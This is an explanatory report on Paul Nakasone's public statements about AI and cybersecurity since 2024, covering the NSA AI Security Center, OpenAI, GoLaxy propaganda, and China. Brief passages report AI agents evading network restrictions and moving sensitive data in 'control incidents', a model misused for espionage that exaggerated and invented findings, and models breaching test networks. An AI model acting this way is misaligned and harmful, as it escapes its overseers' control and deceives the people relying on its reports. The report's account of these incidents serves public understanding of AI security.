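# Paul Nakasone's public views on AI and security since 2024

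## Nakasone's career and the record of public statements

Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from May 2018 to February 2024. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Cyber Command conducts US military operations in cyberspace. Since leaving the Army, Nakasone has run a new Institute of National Security at Vanderbilt University and sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He has also spoken often about whether artificial intelligence (AI) favours hackers or the people who defend networks, what AI means for competition with China, how to protect AI models from theft, and how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use commercial AI.

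Nakasone joined the Army as a military intelligence officer in 1986 and served in Iraq, Afghanistan and South Korea. From October 2016 he headed Army Cyber Command, where he also controlled Joint Task Force-ARES, which coordinated cyber operations against the Islamic State. OpenAI (2024) described him as pivotal in the creation of US Cyber Command and as its longest-serving leader. His background influences what he says about AI. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt experts discuss the future of AI at congressional briefing* quotes him telling an audience that "my thoughts immediately go to how AI can enhance military capabilities", and that this should surprise nobody, given his previous jobs.

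### Two organisations under one officer

Nakasone's former post puts one person in charge of US cyber defence, cyber offence and signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications), according to the Associated Press article *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The NSA and Cyber Command also share resources and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland.

Their interests can conflict. An intelligence agency that has broken into a foreign network usually wants to stay there unnoticed, but a military command that disrupts the same network is likely to expose the agency's access. An officer who leads both has to decide which interest matters more in each case.

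The doctrine most closely tied to Nakasone's tenure is persistent engagement, which means acting against adversaries in cyberspace continuously, outside US networks, instead of waiting for an attack. Most intrusions fall well short of what a government would treat as an act of war. A military that responds only to grave attacks will therefore leave nearly all intrusions unanswered, while adversaries accumulate stolen data and footholds in networks. Under persistent engagement, US operators go into the networks that adversaries work from or through, learn their methods and disrupt their operations. The risk is that the adversary sees this as an attack and retaliates.

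Some ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, hit American infrastructure from abroad. Nakasone disclosed while in office that the US government had taken offensive action against them. He did not specify the action, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well it worked.

On 31 January 2024, days before handing over to General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone told a House committee that Chinese hackers were trying to enter the networks of US critical infrastructure and leave capabilities there for later use. *Committee Exposes China’s Funding of Adversaries and Cyber Against the West*, from AFCEA, a US association for military communications, quotes him as saying, "This is not an episodic threat that we are going to face." He also stressed how much the government depended on companies. Eleven of them had worked with Cyber Command and other agencies against Volt Typhoon,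 the Western name for a Chinese state hacking campaign in critical infrastructure.

### The AI Security Center

Four months earlier, Nakasone had set up a new NSA unit that depended on companies in the same way. In 2023 the NSA and Cyber Command each finished a review of how they would use AI. Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that one finding was a "clear need" to focus on AI security. The Associated Press reported that the NSA's study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

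Nakasone gave two reasons for a dedicated unit, both reported in Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023). Government bodies that own national security systems, and the companies that supply the military, were buying and building more and more AI. Adversaries were also developing AI, and he expected them to "begin to explore and exploit vulnerabilities" in American and allied systems. He gave no public example of such an attack to support this forecast. He also thought the job fell naturally to the NSA, which is responsible for the security of national security systems and already had close ties to defence contractors.

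Nakasone announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. Breaking Defense carried the fullest version of his definition, which describes AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" through practices that guard them against digital attack, theft and damage. Each verb fits a familiar kind of attack. A model learns the wrong thing if somebody plants false or malicious examples in its training data. It does the wrong thing if an attacker's input makes it misclassify a target or carry out a hidden instruction, and it reveals the wrong thing if a user can get it to disclose secrets. Nakasone added that the United States must also stop foreign actors from stealing its AI capabilities.

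The center would pull together AI security work that the NSA was already doing in different places. Its tasks, as Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, and Breaking Defense reported them, were to:

- bring foreign intelligence to bear on AI security;
- develop best practices, methods of evaluation and frameworks for assessing risk;
- help companies understand the threats to their intellectual property;
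- work with industry, national laboratories, universities, other government agencies and selected foreign partners.

Everything on the list was advice or cooperation, and none of it gave the center power over an AI company. Nakasone placed the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the agency's hub for work with private industry, reasoning that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". He did not say who would lead it, how large it might grow or when it would be fully operational.

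At the same event he said that the United States led in AI but that "this lead should not be taken for granted", a warning that most newspapers reported. According to Clark, he said adversaries had spent decades stealing American intellectual property and would now try to co-opt American advances in AI and corrupt their use.

The center released its first publication on 15 April 2024, about ten weeks after Nakasone retired. The NSA (2024) issued it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations that run AI systems built by others, as most government offices and defence contractors do. The NSA promised more guidance on subjects such as data security, model testing and incident response.

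Haugh kept the center and valued it for much the same reasons. The U.S. Air Force quoted him in 2024 on protecting intellectual property and on defending models so that people use them properly. Congress then put the center into law through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the center must develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence techniques", meaning ways of attacking or defeating AI systems. It must also promote secure adoption of AI among defence contractors and the managers of national security systems. The statute makes it harder for a later director to close the center than if it rested only on a director's announcement.

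Further guidance came slowly. In May 2025 the center published advice, issued jointly by the NSA and other agencies, on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems. A May 2026 paper covered the Model Context Protocol, a common message format that software developers use to connect AI models to outside tools and data. The NSA (2026) presented the paper as security advice for automation that relies on AI. The NSA also co-signed guidance led by other agencies, such as an April 2026 Australian paper on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

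The NSA center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, most likely because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the order would replace the term "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that it directs all executive departments and agencies to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead. The technology and the center's mission are the same under the new name. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* still defines the field as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", a phrase Nakasone used three years earlier.

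The center's work has moved somewhat beyond what Nakasone described in 2023. His announcement concentrated on foreign adversaries who attack or steal AI systems. On 20 October 2026, the center and several other agencies released ten practices for handling what the NSA (2026) calls control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. An agent might get around restrictions on network access, move sensitive data somewhere it should not go, or find and exploit a weakness to break into a system. Nakasone's phrase "doing the wrong thing" is broad enough to cover these incidents, but here the danger comes from the AI system and does not require an adversary.

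The center's future place inside the NSA is unsettled. In September 2026 the agency began a reorganisation into five "mission centers", including one for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, found it unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The renamed unit published its October guidance after the reorganisation began, and the NSA website still listed it under the Collaboration Center at that time. The NSA has not said publicly how it will divide the work between this unit and the new mission center for AI.

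### Vanderbilt and OpenAI

Vanderbilt University named Nakasone founding director of its Institute of National Security in May 2024, and the institute opened on 18 September that year. Much of its work is education. The Record's *Nakasone on his new gig at Vanderbilt, deliberations at OpenAI* (2024) reports that at the opening he told reporters about a plan to place 25 Vanderbilt interns in federal agencies, a longer immersion programme for undergraduates and future degrees in national security. He leads the institute with Douglas Adams, an engineering professor.

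The institute also does research on AI, chiefly on its use in propaganda. Vanderbilt University's *Institute of National Security* features the GoLaxy Documents, a Mandarin-language archive about a Chinese company that uses AI, mass data collection and networks of automated accounts to shape political opinion abroad. In February 2026 the William & Flora Hewlett Foundation gave the institute $2.5 million over two years for research on AI-driven information warfare. Part of the money will go towards a test facility called the Synthetic Information Filtering Testbed, according to Vanderbilt University's *General Paul M. Nakasone*. The institute has more recently taken an interest in military autonomy, and scheduled a contest to launch in November 2026 in which undergraduate teams address how soldiers, drones and autonomous systems can work together.

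OpenAI appointed Nakasone to its board on 13 June 2024 and placed him on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. The company wanted help protecting its training computers, its customers' data and its model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. OpenAI also hoped to learn from him how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks faster. Nakasone said in the announcement that OpenAI's mission matched his values and his experience of public service, and that he looked forward to helping make artificial general intelligence "safe and beneficial". Critics objected to having a former NSA director on the board, but he still held the seat in October 2026.

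At the Vanderbilt opening, reporters asked Nakasone whether he was worried that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently left the committee. Nakasone called it "a normal progression of a continuing, advancing company". According to The Record, he said that the committee "did a lot of work" before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and that members had discussed how safe the model was, how sure they were of that and how the company would roll it out. He did not say what the committee concluded, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

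Nakasone is also a director of WitnessAI, which sells software for controlling and securing businesses' use of AI. Both companies stand to gain when governments and firms spend more on AI or on protecting it. Nakasone therefore has an interest in the spending he recommends, though his advice may still be right.

### What the public record consists of

Most of what Nakasone has said about AI since 2024 comes from conference talks, interviews and roundtables with reporters. On 6 October 2026, for example, he spoke at ThreatCon1, a conference held by the security company VulnCheck. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) reports his remarks there on the speed of intrusions, the head start AI may give defenders, the NSA's reorganisation and the government's trouble keeping technical staff. He tends to cover a similar range of topics and to state each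 view in a few sentences, sometimes with a figure from another organisation. Journalists then choose which sentences to print. Policy papers from OpenAI and research from the Vanderbilt institute are longer and more detailed, but they set out those organisations' positions, and he may not share all of them.

The closest Nakasone has come to advising Congress in this period is a briefing in November 2024. The Congressional Staff Association on Artificial Intelligence, a nonpartisan group of staff from both chambers, invited him and Jesse Spencer-Smith, the interim director of Vanderbilt's Data Science Institute, to open its monthly speaker series. Spencer-Smith explained the technology. Nakasone spoke about logistics, autonomous systems and preventing cyberattacks, and said that AI could help turn intelligence from many sources "into something actionable".

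He also asked for a federal AI strategy to address ethics, lost jobs and competition with other countries, and he described the patchwork of state laws as a problem. His model was the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed to fund education in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. He wanted a similar effort for digital skills, to produce leaders "who can speak in both code and policy". Vanderbilt University wrote the public account of the event, and its federal relations office had helped arrange the appearance, so the account is friendly.

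Testimony is given at a hearing, where members of Congress question the witness in public and the committee keeps a formal record of the answers, so a staff briefing does not count. Nakasone's last known testimony was at the hearing on China on 31 January 2024. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, described it as Nakasone's final public appearance as head of the NSA and Cyber Command, according to AFCEA. No formal testimony from after his retirement is known, though only a search of the congressional records could rule it out.

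## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Nakasone left the NSA in February 2024 "convinced that this was going to be an offensive tool", as he recalled a year later in The Record's *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*. He did not explain why in that interview, but the view was common. The argument for it is that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to cover all of them, so anything that makes weaknesses easier to find should help the attacker more. He has since moved, though not steadily, towards the view that AI can favour defenders. Some of his reasons come from online propaganda and others from the hacking of networks, and evidence about one does not always apply to the other.

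### The 2024 elections

Nakasone first expressed doubts about AI's usefulness to attackers when discussing propaganda. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he retired worried about Chinese meddling in US elections and about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Two weeks before the November 2024 presidential election, he told reporters that both "really are nonissues to me". He thought China would see interference in a presidential race as "too high a risk". China had involved itself in a few specific contests in 2022, but he considered broad influence campaigns more typical of Russia and Iran. He also said that adversaries were not using AI in the way some officials had expected, and that their use of ChatGPT was having no impact.

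As an OpenAI director, Nakasone was well placed to know how foreign governments used ChatGPT, but he also had an interest in the answer being reassuring. US intelligence officials were more concerned about China, and said the day after his remarks that they expected Chinese influence operations after the vote.

About a week later, in The Record's *Nakasone says all the news about influence campaigns ahead of Election Day*, he went further and said he was pleasantly surprised that AI platforms had been "really good at defense". He cited OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both had identified adversaries among their users, and a company that finds such users can close their accounts.

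This defence works because a propagandist who uses ChatGPT sends every request to OpenAI's computers, where the company can look for suspicious patterns. Nobody can check requests this way when an adversary downloads a model and runs it on private machines. Account closures in 2024 were therefore good evidence about adversaries who relied on American services but weak evidence about others.

Nakasone sounded more worried in February 2025, when he spoke about hacking at DistrictCon, a security conference in Washington. He asked how soon an AI agent would be able to move through a network, adapt to its layout, evade its defences and choose targets. CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind* quotes him as saying in the same speech that the United States was falling "increasingly behind" its adversaries in cyberspace. As evidence, he cited Chinese intrusions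 and a steady run of ransomware. He cited no case of an AI agent doing what he described.

A month later an interviewer from The Record asked him whether AI would favour cyber defence or offence. "I think the jury's out," he said. He said AI's defensive capabilities in the elections had turned out much better than its offensive ones. He added that offence is hard in general, that AI agents might overcome some of the difficulty, and that the outcome would depend on who used the technology best.

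That last point has held up better than the election example. The election defenders were AI companies that could read what the attackers typed. A hospital or a water utility can't observe the people breaking into its network that way, so success against propaganda is weak evidence of how well it could defend itself.

### GoLaxy

In August 2025, Nakasone briefed reporters at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas about the influence operations described in the GoLaxy files. According to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), he said that the efficiency, speed and scale were unlike anything seen before. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that he warned generative AI was making it far easier for China to produce believable, engaging content. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports that he called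 it a "next generation" phase in Chinese information operations.

The evidence was a leak of 399 pages in Mandarin. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technologist at Vanderbilt, received a link to the pages from a trusted colleague in April 2025. He brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin and was sceptical at first. They later concluded that a disgruntled employee had leaked the files. When Nakasone spoke, outsiders could not yet check the files, though The New York Times had confirmed the operations with current and former US officials. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security released the pages on 8 September.

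Goldstein and Benson summarised the contents in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). GoLaxy's system collects social media posts in bulk, builds psychological profiles from them and tailors messages to the people it has profiled. Fake accounts then deliver the messages. In Hong Kong, the company drew on 180,000 Twitter accounts to identify thousands of participants and opinion leaders in the debate over the 2020 national security law, then used fake accounts to "correct" what they wrote. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it proposed ways to undermine the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes China's claim to the island. It had also profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

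GoLaxy denied nearly all of this. A representative said the company focuses on business intelligence and has no bot network, and in a written statement it denied giving technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. It also removed material about its government work from its website, which makes its denials less credible.

The documents are weaker evidence of how much generative AI GoLaxy was using and what it had collected about people in the United States, two points that matter for Nakasone's warning. In *The GoLaxy Revelations*, a podcast transcript (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein said that the technical diagrams showed an older style of neural network. He and Benson extrapolated the move to generative AI from GoLaxy's partnerships with the supercomputing firm Sugon and the AI company DeepSeek. The files also contain no sample of a conversation between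 an AI persona and a real person. For the United States, Goldstein could see names and photographs but not what the company had collected about anyone.

Nobody knows whether the operations worked, either. Benson said on the podcast that GoLaxy claimed success in Hong Kong and that nobody had tested the claim objectively. In Taiwan, the party GoLaxy opposed won the presidency, although it might have won by more without the campaign. To measure the effect, researchers would have to find the fake accounts, which GoLaxy designed to escape detection, and then estimate what people would have believed without them. Defense One reports that US intelligence officials never assessed the effect of foreign campaigns in 2024, because that would have meant combing through Americans' social media posts.

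Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who has studied influence operations for years, cautioned on the same podcast that contractors who run such campaigns exaggerate in their internal documents. Chinese contractors tend to report how many messages they posted instead of how many people responded. Most accounts in the Chinese networks that her former team at Stanford studied never received a reply, and she could not recall any viral moment that researchers had traced to a Chinese network. In the article Defense One carried, Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that AI can augment influence operations but that it "remains unclear whether it increases their impact".

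Goldstein's main evidence on the other side was his team's own experiment, which used a language model to write messages tailored to individuals from their professional profiles. Between 70 and 80 per cent of recipients clicked through. The rate is high, but getting someone to click on an invitation is very different from changing their politics.

In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly at home and mostly for local officials. The fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage of development, and most systems in the industry still depend on human operators. But Ohlberg expects generative AI to help these firms abroad, because they lack staff who write well in English or other foreign languages.

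Another criticism concerned double standards. In *When counterculture and empire merge*, Poulson describes asking Nakasone at DEF CON how GoLaxy's use of language models differed technologically from US military plans to use them in information operations. Nakasone answered that the two countries are not equivalent "when it comes to the rule of law". That may be a good reason to trust one government more than the other, but it doesn't address the technological difference Poulson asked about.

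The warning is partly consistent with "nonissues", which in 2024 referred to deepfakes and Chinese interference in a US presidential election. GoLaxy's known operations took place in Hong Kong and Taiwan and used invented people to hold written conversations. But he had also argued that broad influence operations were not China's "game", and the GoLaxy files describe a Chinese company that was already offering them when he said it. The account closures that impressed him would not have caught GoLaxy either, if it ran DeepSeek's freely downloadable model on its own or Sugon's machines. At DEF CON, he did not retract his earlier judgement. He proposed persistent engagement, meaning finding the accounts abroad and taking them down, with much more help from private companies.

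### The defender's window

Nakasone's remarks about network defence in the first half of 2026 were mostly gloomy. In February he told Axios that defenders should improve their code and their defences "not once, but all the time". Axios' *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) calls this a model of "persistent defense". It applies the logic of his old doctrine to an organisation's own networks, where the organisation keeps looking for weaknesses instead of waiting for an incident. At the RSAC security conference in March he said the country had "become numb" to intrusions. CyberScoop's *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping* (2026) also reports him saying that the government had lost ground in its work with companies, including at the NSA centre that houses his AI security unit.

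In May he said more bluntly that adversaries were "ahead of where we're at today" and that the country had to catch up. The quotation comes from *There Are Likely Adversaries in Your Network Right Now* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a security compliance company's account of its own event.

On 6 October, at ThreatCon1, he said there was "a defender's window right now within AI". He meant that adversaries had not yet caught up with AI or used it against critical infrastructure and other sensitive organisations, so defenders have time to fix weaknesses first. This seems to reverse his May remark, probably because he was measuring different things. Adversaries can be ahead overall, with undiscovered footholds in American networks, while American companies still have the better AI.

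The phrase "defenders' window" had already appeared in an open letter on OpenAI's website, which more than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had signed on 27 August. Otto (2026) reports in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* that the signatories wanted every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses at once. They asked AI companies to give defenders access, money and training, and asked governments to pay for protecting essential services that lack staff. Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board and his remark matched the company's public campaign, so it is not independent support for the letter.

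Otto's report on ThreatCon1 also links the phrase to a 1 October Washington Post opinion piece about how government can work with companies on AI and cybersecurity. The report does not name the piece's author, and the link alone is not evidence that Nakasone wrote it.

Nakasone bases his case for urgency on breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to others in the network. He cited data from the security company CrowdStrike that put it at hours in 2018 and an average of 29 minutes in 2025. He compared this with an old rule that gives defenders one minute to notice an intrusion, ten to decide what to do and 60 to do it. In 2018, a team that kept to the rule would usually have finished in time. In 2025, the same response would have taken 60 or 71 minutes, depending on whether the 60 includes the earlier steps, and the average intruder would have reached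 other machines at least half an hour before it ended.

Nakasone attributed the faster intrusions to AI, but comparing figures for 2018 and 2025 cannot separate AI's effect from other causes, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Stolen passwords also make an intruder quick and hard to notice, as he has said himself. The rule was always an ideal, and in his March 2025 interview he said that businesses took almost six months on average to find an intruder and another two months to remove it. An organisation that slow would have failed to stop intruders at 2018 speeds too, so the fall to 29 minutes mainly hurts well-run security teams.

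Still, the numbers support his conclusion. If people cannot finish responding in time, defenders can only remove the weakness beforehand or let software respond. Letting software respond is contentious. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that he expects AI agents to fight one another with few humans involved. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, warned against removing people from the review of agents' actions, because defenders need to know who made a decision and why.

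### Whether adversaries have caught up

Some adversaries were using capable AI well before October 2026. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic found and banned the accounts. The case supports what Nakasone said in 2024 about AI companies as defenders. It also means that an adversary can attack with a leading model without building one.

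The lack of large AI-driven attacks on infrastructure may not mean that adversaries are unable to carry them out, either. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Mandia argues that fear of American retaliation will probably keep hackers from shutting off the power. If so, political changes could lead to such attacks at any time.

Nakasone's claims about the technology itself have better support. The research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and no company can watch or ban the people who run them, so the estimate is a rough guide to how long defenders have. Defenders may have less time, because a government could have better unreleased models and attackers can misuse American models in the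 meantime. In June 2026, Threat Beat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap* gave a shorter window of three to five months before foreign adversaries were expected to use comparable capabilities at scale. By that estimate, the window was already closing when Nakasone described it.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests give some idea of how much a lag of six or seven months matters. The institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat its small, weakly defended network. By December, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, unaided, in every completed run. That network had no planted weaknesses. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

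If Epoch AI's figure is right, the best downloadable models were at roughly the April level when Nakasone spoke in October. A downloadable equal of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, would arrive around May or June 2027. The window is therefore real but short, and attackers would be able to do considerably more harm when it closes than they can now. The test conditions did favour the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no defenders were fighting back. The results therefore do not show whether an alert team would have stopped them.

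Nakasone thinks defenders are ahead now but could lose their lead. By contrast, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect attackers to benefit first. Their *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* concludes that this is probable because AI reduces the time, skill and effort an attack takes. Their *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says defence will catch up later if policy and engineering go well.

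Much of the disagreement is about which defenders people mean. A large company with early access to the best models and engineers to act on the results has a head start. A small utility with neither has gained nothing from AI so far, but its attackers have benefited. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that restricting access to the most capable models gives defenders time, but that they will waste it unless somebody sorts the security flaws by urgency and gets the fixes to those who need them.

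An episode two weeks after Nakasone's talk showed both the defenders' head start and how easily they could lose it. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Defenders had found the flaws first, but word leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites for fear that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign yet of large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but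 mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

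## Competition with China and the protection of AI models

Nakasone mainly means China when he warns that adversaries will catch up in AI. In his March 2025 interview with The Record, he said that during his six years at the NSA and Cyber Command, China had "eclipsed all of our adversaries" in the scope and scale of its hacking, and now also in its sophistication. His main evidence was two hacking campaigns, which he thought had different purposes.

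Volt Typhoon hackers hid in the networks of critical infrastructure. Nakasone argued that this could not be espionage, because nobody gathers intelligence from a water supply. He thought China wanted to be able to "wreak havoc" during a period of tension, so that the United States would be busy with trouble at home. Asked about a conflict over Taiwan, he said miscalculation worried him. In 2001 a Chinese fighter struck an American intelligence plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and the two governments spent days negotiating the crew's return. Nakasone doubted that leaders could settle such an incident as calmly today, with social media inflaming both countries.

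Salt Typhoon, by contrast, was "all about intelligence". Its hackers broke into American telecommunications companies and targeted political figures, the Justice Department and the FBI. Nakasone suggested that China wanted to know which of its suspected spies the Americans were watching. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief essay, notes that the breach was so bad that US officials recommended the public use encrypted messaging.

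Nakasone also said the hackers could use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to pick out individuals from the material they had collected. This is plausible, because a telephone company holds far more records than analysts could read. But he offered no evidence, and he had been out of government for a year. When the interviewer asked how he had seen adversaries use AI, he cited the Wall Street Journal and other media.

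### The utility in Littleton

Nakasone illustrated the scale of the problem with Littleton, a Massachusetts town of 10,000 people whose electricity and water utility, he said, had "just discovered" Chinese hackers in its systems. The utility had learned of the breach more than a year earlier. In November 2023, the FBI telephoned its manager, Nick Lawler, and told him that Littleton was one of about 200 victims, according to the American Public Power Association. The security company Dragos found that the hackers had been inside since February 2023, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025).

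The Littleton case supports Nakasone's view of Volt Typhoon's purpose. Littleton is not a major supplier to the federal government or to any military base. Haugh, Nakasone's successor, told CBS that its systems had no economic or intelligence value to China and would be useful only "in a crisis or a conflict", according to the transcript in Red Sky Alliance's *China Attacking US Infrastructure*. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that Dragos found the hackers had stolen information about operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The hackers were therefore gathering some intelligence, but of a kind that a saboteur would need. China denies hacking American infrastructure, and because Volt Typhoon has not shut anything down, the evidence that it planned sabotage is inferred from its choice of targets.

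The Littleton breach is weaker evidence of sophistication. The attackers got in through a firewall flaw that had been public for a year, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, and never reached the control network because the utility had separated it from the office network. Nakasone argues that the hacking is sophisticated because someone who logs in with stolen passwords is very hard to detect, and Volt Typhoon does avoid custom hacking tools that security software might recognise. But this takes patience and discipline rather than advanced technology, and a small utility can do a good deal about it without AI by installing updates and separating its networks.

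### How Nakasone would respond

Nakasone's first priority was to understand how far the Chinese campaigns extend. He also wanted better software, better defences and what he calls "radical partnerships" that combine government intelligence, companies' control over most networks, and universities' expertise. In February 2025 he told reporters that he agreed with calls for more offensive cyber operations, though CyberScoop quotes him adding that offence is "not just the only thing we need".

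Nakasone does not want Congress to define in advance which cyberattacks would trigger an American response. At the RSAC conference in March 2026, his predecessor Mike Rogers proposed legal thresholds based on cost, repair time and deaths. Nakasone objected that fixed red lines would show adversaries how far they could go without consequences, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). Asked where the threshold for a military response lies, he said "whatever the President says it is." But an adversary who doesn't know where the line is may cross it by accident, the kind of miscalculation Nakasone fears over Taiwan.

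The NSA has since moved closer to his priorities. One of the five new organisations in its 2026 restructuring deals only with China. Otto reports that Nakasone called the restructuring "probably necessary" but said its value would depend on how the agency carried it out.

### Four inputs for a national strategy

Nakasone considers AI the most important disruptive technology of the century, and in March 2025 he was still waiting for the Trump administration to explain how the United States would keep its advantage in it. He wanted a national strategy covering data, energy, semiconductors and talent. Models learn from data using specialised semiconductors, which need enormous amounts of electricity. Talented researchers decide what to build and find ways to get more out of the other three resources. A shortage of any one can hold back the rest, as when a data centre has chips but no power to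 run them.

This is a list of what a strategy should cover, and Nakasone has said little about what the government should do under each heading. He has been most specific about semiconductors, saying at RSAC that the United States should never export its most advanced chips to adversaries. Rogers thought export controls should distinguish more carefully between chips, because some matter much more to the military than others. The two positions are compatible if the ban covers only the best chips, but someone then has to decide which chips those are and update that decision as technology improves.

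The list omits security, which can conflict with attracting talent. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models, pointed out that many technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens and that the companies could not replace them. Government security clearances take too long for such a fast-moving industry. Requiring every AI researcher to pass the NSA's checks would protect secrets better, but it would also drive away some of the people Nakasone wants to attract.

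### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. Two months later, Nakasone hinted that the timing was deliberate. He said that Sam Altman and other executives had announced Stargate, a $100 billion data centre project, at the White House, and that DeepSeek had released R1 two days later. "I'm sure that was just by chance," he said, laughing. DeepSeek actually released R1 the day before the Stargate announcement, so the release could not have been a response to it, though the company may have deliberately chosen the day of the presidential inauguration.

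Nakasone objected to DeepSeek mainly on privacy grounds. He said he didn't use it, and asked where it stored users' data and what else that data might be used for. He compared the problem to Chinese-owned TikTok. The concern is reasonable for people who use DeepSeek's own app or website, but it doesn't apply to a company that downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, because DeepSeek then receives none of its data.

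The interviewer also suggested that DeepSeek lacked safeguards and might explain how to build a bomb. Nakasone said that this concerned him, but soon returned to data. Missing safeguards are arguably the harder problem, because they also affect the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded, which nobody can withdraw. Nakasone is a director of OpenAI, one of DeepSeek's main competitors, so his advice to avoid DeepSeek also serves OpenAI's commercial interests.

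A month later he interviewed Altman at Vanderbilt's annual security summit. Nearly all the opinions in Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman on future AI* are Altman's. Altman said that the United States and "the democratic world" should build the future of AI, and that managing something so powerful would require international coordination. Nakasone asked about the lessons of ChatGPT. He has wanted the United States to lead in AI since his time in office, but moderating the interview is not evidence that he agrees with Altman about coordination.

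### Stealing a model

Nakasone warned about the theft of AI well before DeepSeek became famous. In 2023 he told a House subcommittee that the NSA had urged American companies to secure their AI intellectual property because it "will be a target of our adversaries". He did not name China, but Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* notes that he often called the country the main threat to American intellectual property.

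Later events have supported the warning. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company designed its AI. In 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

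Nakasone has made no known public statement specifically about model weights since 2024. When he joined its board, OpenAI (2024) promised to secure "our sensitive model weights", but those are the company's words. The episode description for his February 2026 interview on The Cipher Brief's *State Secrets* (2026) mentions cyber threats in general but not weights. His position on weights therefore has to be inferred from his broader warnings about intellectual property.

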